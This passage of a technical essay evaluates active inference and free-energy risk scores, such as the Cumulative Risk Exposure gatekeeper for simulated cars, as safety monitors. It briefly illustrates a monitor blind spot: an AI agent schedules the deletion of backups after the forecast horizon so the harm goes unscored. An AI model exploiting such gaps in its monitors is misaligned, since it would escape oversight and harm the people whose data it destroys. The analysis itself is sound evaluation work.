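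To compare agents, Wei writes each as solving a decision problem over beliefs. In the pump example, the agent starts with a fifty-fifty belief, and each action leads to some new belief. The agents differ in what they count as reward and how they forecast their own future beliefs. Wei's baseline is a naive agent that plans as if it will never learn from future observations.

| Agent | Reward at each step | Forecast of its own belief after probing | Wrong pump costs 2 | Wrong pump costs 0.4 |
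|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Minus the loss | Certainty | Probes | Doesn't probe |
| Naive | Minus the loss | Still fifty-fifty | Doesn't probe | Doesn't probe |
| Expected free energy | Minus the loss, plus information gain | Still fifty-fifty | Probes | Probes |

All three agents would use a reading if they had one, but the naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it never has a reason to use the probe. The information term gives it a reason. Wei therefore describes expected free energy as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy, with information gain substituting for the value of information that the naive agent misses.

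In the pump example, this correction saves 0.5 when a mistake costs 2 and wastes 0.3 when a mistake costs 0.4. Wei's mathematics shows why the result can go either way. The benefit of anticipating an observation is at most proportional to the square root of twice the information gain. For the pumps, the probe is therefore worth at most about 1.18 times the cost of a mistake, and its actual value is 0.5 times that cost. The limit also means that an observation with no information gain has no value. There is no matching lower limit, so an observation with a large information gain can still be worthless.

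Wei's main theorem concerns regret, which is how far an agent's long-run reward falls short of the Bayes-optimal agent's. It gives an upper limit for each of the other two agents:

naive agent: regret ≤ A + B × I

expected free energy agent: regret ≤ A + B × I − D × I

The term I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and A covers the agents' other planning errors. The remaining terms are B = (C + 1)γR/(1 − γ)² and D = (C + 1)/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, R is the largest reward or loss in a single step, and C is an upper bound on how much more often an agent reaches a given situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does.

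The improvement can be small. D/B equals (1 − γ)/(γR). If γ is 0.9 and the worst outcome is an accident with a preference probability of 0.01, R is 4.6 nats and the information term lowers the B × I part of the limit by about 2.4%. A lower upper limit on regret also does not prove that the agent's actual regret is lower.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough that, on average, the reward gained from an observation outweighs the loss of later information gain. The expected free energy agent must also be at least as close to optimal as the naive agent by one measure of planning error, so the theorem assumes part of what an evaluator would want to find out. Finally, every step must yield at least 2 nats of information, roughly what an agent gets from identifying one of seven or eight equally likely possibilities. Wei calls this last assumption conservative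 and "partly numerically motivated", because it simplifies the comparison.

The pump example has a gain of 0.693 nats, so it falls outside the theorem and does not contradict it. Many practical problems probably fall outside it too. Wei notes that in many environments the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three agents behave almost identically.

### Agents distracted by information

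Wei warns that the information term can leave an agent "distracted" from its task. A perfect probe gives an agent 0.693 nats if its belief is fifty-fifty, 0.325 nats if it is 90% sure, and nothing if it is certain. The agent can therefore collect the most information where uncertainty keeps coming back.

Suppose the fault moves to a random pump every night and there is no penalty for replacing the wrong one. Each morning, the agent again sees a 50% chance that either pump is faulty, and each day it loses an extra 0.5 units by probing. After 30 days, it has lost 15 units to get information that nobody can use.

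The usual remedy is to raise β, which gives losses more weight against information gain. In the pump example, the agent probes whenever 0.5β is less than 0.693, or β is below 1.386. Probing is right if a mistake loses 2 and wrong if it loses 0.4. Above 1.386 the agent never probes, which is wrong in the first case and right in the second. No single β works for both cases, so a designer would have to know the value of the information before choosing β.

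Sophisticated inference, the recursive version of active inference, lets an agent anticipate what it will learn, so its expected loss already includes the value of information. Wei points out that adding a reward for information gain makes the agent's policy no longer match the Bayes-optimal one.

Suppose the agent accounts for the cost of a wrong replacement but would never find out that it had made one. If a mistake costs 0.4, probing scores 0.807 and guessing scores 1.2. The agent picks the lower score, so it wrongly probes. If it would see the mistake tomorrow, both plans eventually reveal the faulty pump, so their information gains cancel out and the agent correctly decides not to probe. Raising β does fix an agent that accounts for the cost of mistakes. When the mistake would go unseen, any β above 2.31 gives the right decision, and a β high enough to make information irrelevant makes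 the agent Bayes-optimal.

### Where active inference differs from ordinary planning

In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), of Eindhoven University of Technology, show that several planning methods can be written as the variational free energy of a model that includes preferences, and differ only in which entropies they add to it. The part specific to active inference is the drive to seek information, which they call a "unique entropic contribution".

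In the later version by Nuijten and colleagues, ordinary reward planning adds a penalty for uncertainty about which action to take in each state. This correction stops the planner from assuming good luck. Active inference then adds three more terms at each step:

2 H[o | x, θ] − H[o | x] − H[next state | state, action]

Here θ stands for fixed but unknown features of the world, such as the layout of a map. The two observation terms can be regrouped as

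H[o | x, θ] − ( H[o | x] − H[o | x, θ] )

The first part is ambiguity, the noise that would remain in an observation even if the agent knew θ. The part in brackets is the expected information gain about θ, which active inference researchers call novelty.

These terms changed between versions. The 2025 paper by Nuijten and Lukashchuk adds H[o | x, θ] only once and has no H[o | x] term. It used the first version of the epistemic priors, in which de Vries and colleagues measured ambiguity without assuming that θ was known, so part of the ambiguity cancelled the novelty. If θ is the identity of the faulty pump, the 2025 observation terms add nothing to the score of a perfect probe, while the 2026 terms reward it with 0.693 nats. An agent using the earlier terms would have no reason to probe, although both papers call the result active inference.

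### The grid-world experiments

The Eindhoven group tested the information terms by removing them and comparing the results. Nuijten and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per method on each of three small worlds:

- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice on a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes. It can spend one step on a scan, which makes its hole sensors almost perfect for the rest of the episode.
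- In RockSample, there are three rocks on a 4 × 4 grid, each good or bad with equal probability. Collecting a good rock earns 2, collecting a bad one costs 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from a distance, and the check becomes more reliable as it gets closer.
- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold while avoiding four pits and a monster. It senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster, and a scan sharpens these signals for one step only.

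De Vries and colleagues used three other tasks. In the T-maze, a cue reveals which of two arms holds a reward. The Reactivity Maze also has a cue, but then moves the agent to a random position, so no fixed sequence of actions can reliably reach the goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. In DoorKey, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

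| Task | Best result without the observation terms | Full active inference | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 54.5% success | 95.9% success | Not reported |
| RockSample | Reward of 1.00 | Reward of 4.01 | About 4.0 |
| Wumpus World | 24.0% success | 40.7% success | Not reported |
| T-maze | 52% success | 100% success | 100% success |
| Reactivity Maze | Reward of 0.33 | Reward of 1.00 | Reward of 1.00 |
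| DoorKey | 89% success | 89% success | Not reported |

The information terms clearly help in five of the six tasks. However, neither paper includes a Bayes-optimal agent, so the experiments don't show that active inference improves on Bayesian decision theory.

In RockSample, an agent that collects an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, so every agent without the novelty term walks straight to the exit and earns 1. Nuijten and colleagues explain that without novelty, "CHECK has no value", but that is true only for planners that cannot foresee using the result. The baseline planners choose each action based on the agent's position, which does not record what a check revealed, so they cannot represent a plan to collect the rock if the check shows it is good. Wei's naive agent has the same limitation.

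A Bayes-optimal agent could stand next to each rock, check it with certainty and collect it only if it was good. This would earn an average of 1 per rock, or 4.0 in total including the exit. The active inference agent matched this with 4.01, and the slight excess is luck in how many rocks were good. That is a good result for an approximation that avoids the full Bayes-optimal calculation. The active inference agent also reached the maximum in the T-maze and the Reactivity Maze, so a Bayes-optimal agent could not have done better there.

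Including the missing baseline was possible. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons about an algorithm for solving POMDPs, and this version has only 16 positions and 8 combinations of good and bad rocks. In Wumpus World, the comparison would show whether 40.7% is close to the best possible result or far below it.

Most of these tasks also make information useful, so they can't show much about whether rewarding it distracts the agent. DoorKey is a partial exception, because the agent finds the key and the door by moving around anyway. There the information terms left the success rate at 89% but raised the average number of steps from 27.3 to 30.7. De Vries and colleagues say the terms neither helped nor hindered, which is fair for the success rate and the mean reward, since the latter barely changed. But the increase in steps is too large to attribute to chance,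 and it would matter if each step carried a significant penalty.

The penalty for gathering information also varies between tasks. In Frozen Lake, scanning has a tenth of the prior weight of a move, a penalty of 2.3 nats. In Wumpus World, the weight is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.36 nats. An evaluator would want to know how sensitive the results are to these settings.

Standard active inference, which compares fixed plans, also did poorly in the Reactivity Maze. It visited the cue in 66% of episodes and earned 0.56 on average, while sophisticated inference visited the cue in every episode and earned 0.96. Both methods reward information, so much of the difference comes from whether the agent can plan to react to what it learns.

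### The case for rewarding information anyway

Supporters of active inference hold that information can matter even when it does not improve a specified decision. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes active inference as optimal in two senses, one from Bayesian decision theory and the other from experimental design. In the second sense, which follows an approach Dennis Lindley set out in 1956, a scientist chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain. "Bayes-optimal" in this paper therefore means more than maximising expected utility, and an evaluator should check which meaning a safety document uses.

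Information gain is a reasonable guide for designing experiments when nobody can list the decisions the results will inform. For example, engineers who commission a new kind of plant may not know how it can fail, so they cannot calculate how much loss a measurement will prevent. Information gain is harder to justify in a risk metric whose designers have already specified the losses.

Friston and colleagues demonstrate their approach with a puzzle about three coloured balls. The agent can look at one ball at a time and has to name the correct colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball. The agent does not know this rule and starts with 81 candidates. It found the rule in 19.4 trials on average when its score included information gain about rules and model parameters,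 and in 28.5 trials when the score left this out.

This is good evidence that seeking information speeds up learning. It is weaker evidence about how to balance learning against avoiding harm, because the agent had no preference between right and wrong answers until it had settled on a rule. Before that, it guessed on almost every move and was often wrong. In an industrial plant, such an agent would experiment without regard to accidents and start avoiding them only after it had settled on a rule.

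In another simulation, Friston and colleagues gave the agent the rule from the start. After working out the answer, it still looked at the remaining ball, whose colour could not affect its choice. This did no harm, because looking carried no penalty and the agent still answered correctly. If looking carried a small penalty, a Bayes-optimal agent would stop once it knew the answer, but an agent rewarded for gaining information might not.

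Friston and colleagues also argue that conventional learning methods cannot produce this curiosity, because the information an action offers depends on the agent's current beliefs. This objection is fair for methods that assign a fixed value to each state of the world. But the Bayes-optimal policy assigns values to beliefs, and Wei cites reinforcement learning agents that have learned to explore in a structured way.

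The more practical argument is that planning can take less computation. An exact planner has to consider how it would respond to every possible observation. With five actions and two possible observations at each step, there are ten branches per step and a trillion after twelve steps. Nuijten and Lukashchuk break the problem into local calculations, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states instead of exponentially with the number of steps. In the T-maze, for example, De Vries and colleagues needed a table of 180,256 numbers to plan four steps ahead. By the same count, a version split into separate steps would need fewer than 1,000.

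Most of this reduction in computation comes from not tracking every belief the agent might come to hold, rather than from rewarding information. Information gain then makes up for some of what the planner misses. Nuijten and Lukashchuk note that the most demanding part of the computation is the same in ordinary planning as inference, and that the information term adds more. They also say that the remaining computation is still too demanding for large state spaces. Nuijten and colleagues add that the usual convergence guarantees do not apply to their method, so they had to tune it for each task.

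De Vries and colleagues also want planning to be interruptible, so that an agent has a usable answer whenever time runs out. In their example, a plan must be ready within 5 milliseconds. A rough answer in time may well prevent more accidents than an exact one that arrives too late.

These are good reasons to use an approximation, but there are others to compare it with. Wei mentions a 1996 method in which a robot pursues its goal when its uncertainty is low and otherwise acts to reduce that uncertainty, and a newer family called information-directed sampling. A fair test would give each method the same simulator, losses and computing time, and add a Bayes-optimal agent wherever the problem is small enough. It would also include information that cannot improve any decision. In RockSample, researchers could add a fourth rock that the agent can check but never collect, and count how often each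 agent incurs a loss to check it.

The people or programs that use a risk score make the later decisions. If a monitor rates each plan once and nobody acts on what the plan reveals, the information has no value to those users, and subtracting information gain from the score only makes some dangerous plans look safer.

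## Examining a published metric: Cumulative Risk Exposure

Walters and colleagues used Cumulative Risk Exposure to score the gatekeepers of their simulated cars. The metric is a good test case because they published the formula, the experiment and the code, and stated which parts of the formula they used.

### The formula

The risk at a future step t has two parts:

risk(t) = E[ −ln p̃(o) ] ± (1/β) × H

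The first part is the expected cost of the outcomes under the preference distribution. H is the entropy term, which in this formula is the information gain. The gatekeeper discounts the risk at each step and adds up the results:

Cumulative Risk Exposure = Σ γ^t × risk(t)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a crash in the tenth step counts 39% as much as a crash in the first. Harm after the last simulated step doesn't count. If an AI agent schedules the deletion of a company's backups for Friday and the forecast ends on Thursday, the deletion adds nothing to the agent's score.

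The formula rewards information with a minus sign, as expected free energy does, and penalises it with a plus sign, as the free energy of the future does. Walters and colleagues suggest the plus sign for safety-critical uses, where exploration is unwelcome, and the minus sign for fields such as research, corporate strategy and the arts. A safety document that cites the metric therefore has to state which sign it uses.

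The notation also makes it easy to apply β twice by mistake. The preference distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, which already multiplies the loss by β, and a programmer who uses it may also keep the 1/β in front of H. If β is 0.1, information then counts ten times as much as intended. Walters and colleagues evidently mean to apply β once, because they later write the score as β × expected loss ± H, plus a constant.

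### How the gatekeepers work

The simulated highway has 24 cars. Twelve are background traffic, which the researchers set to change lanes more readily than usual. The other twelve are the cars under study, and each can drive in a Hotshot or a Defensive style. Hotshot cars follow more closely and change lanes more aggressively.

A car with a gatekeeper starts out as a Hotshot. Every 5 steps, the gatekeeper simulates 128 futures, each 10 steps long, and calculates the car's score. It replaces that score with the average over the car's neighbourhood. The car switches to Defensive if the average rises above 2.2, and back to Hotshot if it later falls below 1.8. The gap around the central threshold of 2 stops the car from rapidly switching back and forth between styles.

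Some of these details could cause trouble in a real safety system:

- **Averaging over neighbours.** This makes each car respond to the danger around it, but it can also hide one car's danger. If one car scores 6 and its four neighbours score 0.5 each, the average is 1.6 and nobody slows down.
- **Slow switching.** The researchers phase in each change of style over 10 steps, which is as long as the forecast. A hazard that first appears at the end of the forecast may arrive before the car is fully Defensive.
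- **No comparison between styles.** The gatekeeper compares one score with a threshold. Bayesian decision theory would compare the expected loss of driving defensively with that of driving aggressively. The results can differ when a truck is close behind and braking is the more dangerous option.

The gatekeeper also hides its preference distribution from the car so that the car can't learn to exploit it. This precaution is sensible with any loss function, but the experiment doesn't test it because its cars follow fixed rules and don't learn.

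### Crashes and losses

Walters and colleagues ran each of four configurations 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps per run. Two were baselines in which all twelve cars drove the same way throughout, as Hotshots in one and defensively in the other. Four cars had gatekeepers in the third configuration, and all twelve had them in the fourth.

The Hotshot baseline had many more crashes and a higher average loss than the Defensive baseline. With four gatekeepers, crashes were "slightly but measurably" below the Hotshot baseline. With twelve, crashes stayed close to the Defensive baseline for the first half of the run and then rose above it. The twelve gatekeepers did best around step 25, when their average loss was well below that of both baselines.

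Walters and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of counts. The crash axis is marked up to 750 of the 1,200 runs, so the traffic was far more dangerous than on any real highway. They made collisions common on purpose, to have enough to compare.

The gatekeepers sometimes beat the Defensive baseline on loss even though their cars crashed more, because the loss function also rewards speed. Someone who cared only about crashes would do better to leave every car in the Defensive style.

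The paper's abstract also claims that even a few gatekeepers can produce "significant positive externalities" for safety. An externality here would be a benefit to cars without a gatekeeper, but the published results don't show crashes for those cars separately.

Two further checks would make the results easier to interpret. First, a control group could switch cars to defensive driving at random, matching the share that drove defensively in the experiment, which was between 10% and 40% for most of the run. This would show how much of the benefit comes from timing and how much from having some cars drive defensively. Second, because a run ended when one of four tracked cars crashed, an evaluator should find out whether the averages include runs that have already ended. Leaving them out would make the configurations that crash most look better than they are.

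### What the experiment tested

Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy term from the metric the gatekeepers used because the simulated world was fully observable and they assumed their loss function and preferences were accurate. They state that the metric is then "identical to time-discounted expected utility", as one would expect from converting preference probabilities to losses.

The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to simulate the next few moments and drive more cautiously when the expected loss is high. It does help, at least when the gatekeeper's simulator matches the world. Even a bad result would not have counted against the free energy principle, so the experiment did not test it. Walters and colleagues conclude by contrasting their metric with "simple loss measures", but the gatekeepers' score was an expected loss.

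The paper's reason for dropping the entropy term is also weak, because a gatekeeper that can see every car still can't predict with certainty what will happen next. If a plan has a 10% chance of a crash and the gatekeeper will observe whether it happens, the paper's formula gives an information gain of 0.325 nats, not zero. The gatekeepers could have estimated this term from the 128 futures they were already simulating, so the same experiment could have tested the full formula.

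In a footnote, Walters and colleagues reply that the value of the complete formula "will become more evident" in future experiments where agents cannot observe everything. This is a reasonable hope for agents that act on what they learn, as the grid-world agents did, but a gatekeeper mainly has to judge whether a plan is dangerous.

### Where the safety content enters

The metric's judgements about safety come from the loss function, the temperature and the threshold, all of which people chose.

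The loss function combines a reward for driving near a target speed, a fixed penalty for collisions and a reward for defensive driving. The defensive reward falls with the square of two cars' closing speed, divided by the distance between them. This reduction halves for each lane that separates the cars. Doubling the closing speed therefore quadruples the main part of the reduction, which is consistent with braking distance growing with the square of speed. This is sound traffic engineering, and it is much of the reason the score tracks danger.

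The score also rises when a car is slow, because speed is part of the loss. A car stuck behind a slow truck could cross the "risk" threshold without being in danger, and the gatekeeper would then make it drive even more cautiously. An evaluator would want separate scores for danger and delay.

To set the temperature, stakeholders state how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. Then

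β = ln(ratio) / (largest loss − smallest loss)

If the best outcome is 1,000 times more desirable than the worst and the losses span a range of 10, β is ln(1,000)/10, or about 0.69. A ratio of 100 would give 0.46. Few people have a considered opinion on whether a safe journey is 100 or 1,000 times more desirable than a crash, and the formula doesn't help them decide.

In the experiment, β did not affect the ranking of plans because there was no entropy term to weigh against the loss. In the full metric, it determines how much loss one nat of information offsets, which is 1.4 units when β is 0.69. Suppose the stakeholders realise that a much worse accident is possible, with a loss of 1,000, and keep the ratio at 1,000 to 1. β falls to 0.0069 and one nat now offsets a loss of 145 units, so adding the catastrophe to the list has made the metric far less sensitive to every loss on it.

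Walters and colleagues chose the threshold of 2 by hand and report results for no other value. Over ten steps, it corresponds to an average loss of 0.2 per step without discounting, or 0.31 if γ is 0.9 and the first step counts in full. Over 20 steps without discounting, the average loss needed to reach the threshold would fall to 0.1. The losses plotted in the experiment lie on a scale marked from 0.125 to 0.2, so nearly all the traffic would count as too risky with the longer forecast.

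They acknowledge that the score's scale matters for setting a threshold, and rightly expect the choice to be easier when the loss has real units. An operator who knows the losses can intervene whenever continuing has a higher expected loss than intervening, as the plant operator did. If the losses are uncertain, developers can choose a threshold on one set of runs, such as the highest value that still catches 95% of crashes, and count the false alarms. They should then repeat the count on new runs with different traffic.

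### Rare disasters

An average over simulated futures can hide a small chance of something terrible. These three plans have the same expected loss:

| Plan | Expected loss | Information gain (nats) | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A 50% chance of losing 20 | 10 | 0.693 | 20 |
| A 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 10 | 0.056 | 1,000 |

The experiment's version of the metric gives all three plans the same score. The full formula separates them if the hidden state is which outcome occurs and the gatekeeper will see that outcome. With β at 0.69, however, the disaster never gets the highest score, whether the formula uses a plus or a minus sign. With a plus sign, the scores are 6.91, 7.60 and 6.96, leaving out a shared constant, so the coin flip looks most dangerous. With a minus sign, they are 6.91, 6.21 and 6.85, so the certain loss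 looks most dangerous.

The entropy term depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't reflect the size of a loss. A 1% chance of loss contributes 0.056 nats whether the loss is 1,000 or a billion. If the loss becomes ten times larger and ten times less likely, the term falls to 0.008 nats.

The last column of the table is a standard measure called conditional value at risk. Electricity planners face the same problem when deciding how much blackout risk to accept. *Measures of Reliability Risk for the Australian Energy Sector* (2026) notes that the current Australian standard uses the mean amount of energy that customers go without, which is simple to understand but may under-represent extreme events. It describes conditional value at risk as widely used where extreme losses are relatively common, but warns that the measure does not show how far the tail extends. For example, a 0.1% chance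 of losing 10,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

A steeper loss function would also help. If the designers square the losses before averaging, the three plans score 100, 200 and 10,000. Walters and colleagues similarly say that stakeholders who want fewer collisions can raise the collision penalty or change the preference distribution. Either remedy is a choice of utility function, which an ordinary expected-loss score can include just as easily.

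A risk formula cannot account for a disaster that never appears in the simulations. With 128 simulated futures, the chance of missing an event is 28% if its probability is 1%, and 88% if its probability is 0.1%. Conditional value at risk is even more sensitive to this problem, since the worst 1% of 128 futures is a single future. A gatekeeper for rare disasters needs many more simulations, or it has to simulate hazards more often than they occur and correct the average afterwards.

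### Experiments since then

No published experiment appears to have tested the full version of Cumulative Risk Exposure as a gatekeeper. Several from 2026 tested something related.

The closest study, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), compared planners with the same search method and horizon, with and without a reward for information. In one task, an agent inspects eight components, each with a 30% chance of a hidden fault. Before declaring each component sound or faulty, it can run a visual test with a small penalty or a more reliable test with a larger one. The penalty is 50 for a missed fault and 5 for a false alarm.

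| Planner | Correct diagnoses | Missed faults per run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for information | 73.0% | 0.07 | −17.85 |
| Expected free energy | 87.9% | 0.08 | −20.60 |
| Information weighted five times as much | 94.9% | 0.10 | −22.82 |

Rewarding information made the diagnoses more accurate but did not reduce missed faults. The figures imply that it cut false alarms from about 2.1 to 0.9 per run. The additional testing lowered the reward by more than the reduction in false alarms raised it, so the average reward fell. With 16 components, accuracy again rose and missed faults stayed about the same, but the first two planners did not clearly differ in reward.

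The information term did help in another task, where an agent had to find one target among 64 squares by scanning. The agent succeeded 66.5% of the time with the term and 2.5% without it. The planners forecast only two steps ahead, so without the term their plans were unlikely to account for the benefit of scanning. An evaluator who tests a gatekeeper with a short forecast should therefore also test it with a longer one, to see whether the information term still makes a difference.

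Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to tune the weight on information, because cost and information gain are both measured in nats. But they put the task's rewards straight into the formula, so the loss of 50 for a missed fault counts as 50 nats. Dividing every reward by ten would not change an ordinary planner's choices, but it would make information count ten times as much for the active inference agent. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, describe the exchange rate between reward and information as "unspecified by the core theory", which seems right. Cooper and Velasquez suggest a higher weight on information for safety-critical uses, though in the eight-component task a higher weight did not reduce missed faults.

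Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that information gain can be a poor guide when the reward function is fixed. As an agent repeats an action, the information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tries, while the error in its estimates shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. After 100 tries, the first factor is 0.01 and the second is 0.1. The agent can therefore stop trying an action before it has estimated the action's value accurately, and settle permanently on a worse one. Taking the square root of the information gain and rescaling it fixes this, but the corrected agent's guarantee is no better than those of existing methods.

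The corrected version has an advantage over some of those methods when the goals depend on data the agent has already collected. Designers of most risk metrics fix the loss function in advance, so this advantage wouldn't apply. It might apply if regulators kept revising their definition of harm after studying the system's record.

The best evidence for the information terms comes from agents that must learn how their world works. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) gave an agent four control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright, without a model of any of them. By its tenth attempt, the agent kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time. Without the information terms, the same agent didn't reach the goal in its tenth attempt on three of the four problems, although random actions reached it. These are strong results for exploration,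 but a gatekeeper of the kind Walters and colleagues built already has a simulator and isn't meant to explore. Nuijten and de Vries also say that the scale of the preferences acts as an exploration weight. On the three problems where they varied it, the agent still succeeded with a scale one tenth as large.

The driving simulation in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) includes a hidden hazard, which Walters and colleagues' highway lacked. A car approaches an obstacle that hides a pedestrian, who may hesitate, turn back or rush out. The active inference car crashed in 5.3% of 600 runs, compared with 41.3% for a car that always slowed down near the obstacle, 27.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 82.2% for one that reacted only to visible pedestrians.

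Chen and colleagues then varied two of the car's settings. When they lowered its initial belief that a pedestrian was there from 80% to zero, the crash rate rose from 5.3% to 75%. When they included abrupt pedestrian movements in 80% of the planner's simulations instead of none, the crash rate fell from 9.5% to 2.3%. They did not remove the information term, so we don't know how much it contributed. A planner that minimises expected loss could use the same initial belief and the same simulated movements.

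### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues' hidden pedestrian would make a good setting for a direct test of the full metric. Researchers could give several gatekeepers the same car, simulator, initial beliefs and loss function, and change only the score:

| Gatekeeper | Score |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average loss over the simulated futures |
| Tail risk | Average loss in the worst 1% of them |
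| Full metric, minus sign | β × expected loss − information gain |
| Full metric, plus sign | β × expected loss + information gain |
| Random control | None; it switches to Defensive at random, as often as the others do |

Each gatekeeper should have the same computing time per decision. If calculating the information gain takes half that time, the expected-loss gatekeeper should be able to use that half for more simulations. The test should also include cars that always drive defensively and cars that always drive aggressively.

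The researchers would then use separate practice runs to set each gatekeeper's threshold, and β for the full metric, so that every gatekeeper makes the car drive defensively for the same share of the time. Otherwise the car whose gatekeeper intervenes most would probably crash least, whatever score the gatekeeper uses. The test would also be worth repeating with gatekeepers that score both driving styles and choose the better one.

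*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model for this without using free energy. Its controller predicts the chance that each available action will soon cause a safety violation. It rules out actions whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold that the user sets, and if none remains, it takes the least risky one. In simulated adults with diabetes, it kept blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time, the best result of the methods tested, although some others were better at preventing low blood sugar. Liu and colleagues also report that each decision took 4.4 milliseconds to compute, compared with 61.9 for a planner that tracked beliefs about the hidden state.

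The test needs runs with no pedestrian, to measure unnecessary braking, and a few runs in which a collision is much more severe than usual, to check whether the tail-risk score is worth including. It should also vary when and how the car can see behind the obstacle. In one version, moving sideways would give the car that view in time to brake. In another, the view would come too late to help, and in a third, the car would have to drive closer to the pedestrian to get it. If a car using the minus-sign metric looked equally often in all three, the information term would be making it look even when looking didn't make it safer.

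If the expected-loss gatekeeper did as well as the full metric throughout, developers could drop the entropy term and would no longer need to choose a sign and a temperature. If one version of the full metric led to fewer crashes for the same amount of defensive driving, that would be good evidence for using that version in similar traffic.

The researchers would need more runs than Walters and colleagues used. With 1,200 independent runs per gatekeeper, they could reliably detect a fall in the crash rate from 5% to just under 3%. They would need about 6,700 per gatekeeper to detect a fall from 5% to 4%.

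## Putting Bayesian decision theory to the same test

Expected loss has to meet the same standard as a free-energy score, because Bayesian decision theory can fit almost any behaviour if the analyst chooses the beliefs and utilities afterwards.

### What the utility theorems assume

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms already chooses as if maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in the 1940s. They considered a person choosing between gambles with known probabilities and assumed four things:

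- The person can compare any two gambles.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

We can then assign each outcome a utility so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for people who start without probabilities, deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from his axioms.

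The theorem cannot fail a test, but the claim that a given person obeys the axioms can. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, one between gambles A and B and one between C and D:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let u be the utility of an amount in millions. Preferring A to B means that u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

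0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C means that 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) is greater than 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), which gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

The two inequalities contradict each other, so no utilities for the three amounts can explain both choices. Expected utility theory is therefore false as a description of the people who choose this way.

Many decision theorists would reply that these people are making a mistake, and that the theory describes how people ought to choose. This position is reasonable, but no observed choice could count against it.

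### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender can also rescue the description by treating "getting nothing" as two different outcomes. Getting nothing from gamble B might feel much worse than getting it from D, because the person turned down a certain million. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has 1.2, getting nothing has 0, and getting nothing after turning down a certain million has −2. Then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D has 0.12. Choosing A over B and D over C now maximises expected utility.

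This may be good psychology, since people do feel regret. But the defender chose the −2 after seeing the answers, so the fit is not evidence for it. A new choice could test it. With these utilities, a 99% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 1.17, so the person should take it over a certain million. If the person refuses, these utilities are wrong. A defender who responds by splitting another outcome, and keeps doing so after each failure, never has to give up the theory.

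Every possible behaviour also maximises some reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes one that gives 1 for whatever action the agent takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. An operator who stops the plant every Tuesday and otherwise ignores the alarm maximises this reward.

The claim that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. The same is true of the claim that a system minimises free energy, if the system meets the principle's conditions. The utility claim becomes testable once somebody lists the outcomes and their utilities before looking at the behaviour.

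### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Evaluators often want to work in the opposite direction and infer what a person or an AI system wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this needs assumptions about how the agent plans. Suppose an operator always stops the plant when the alarm sounds and runs it otherwise. At least three explanations fit:

| Goal | Planning |
|---|---|
| Avoid accidents and needless stops | Chooses the best action for the goal |
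| Cause accidents and needless stops | Chooses the worst action for the goal |
| None | Follows the rule "stop when the alarm sounds" |

More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a goal and a way of planning. Any such program also specifies the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But a few extra lines turn that behaviour program into the explanation with no goal, which is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A few extra lines also turn a sensible explanation into one with the opposite goal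 and the opposite planning, which is therefore almost as simple. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

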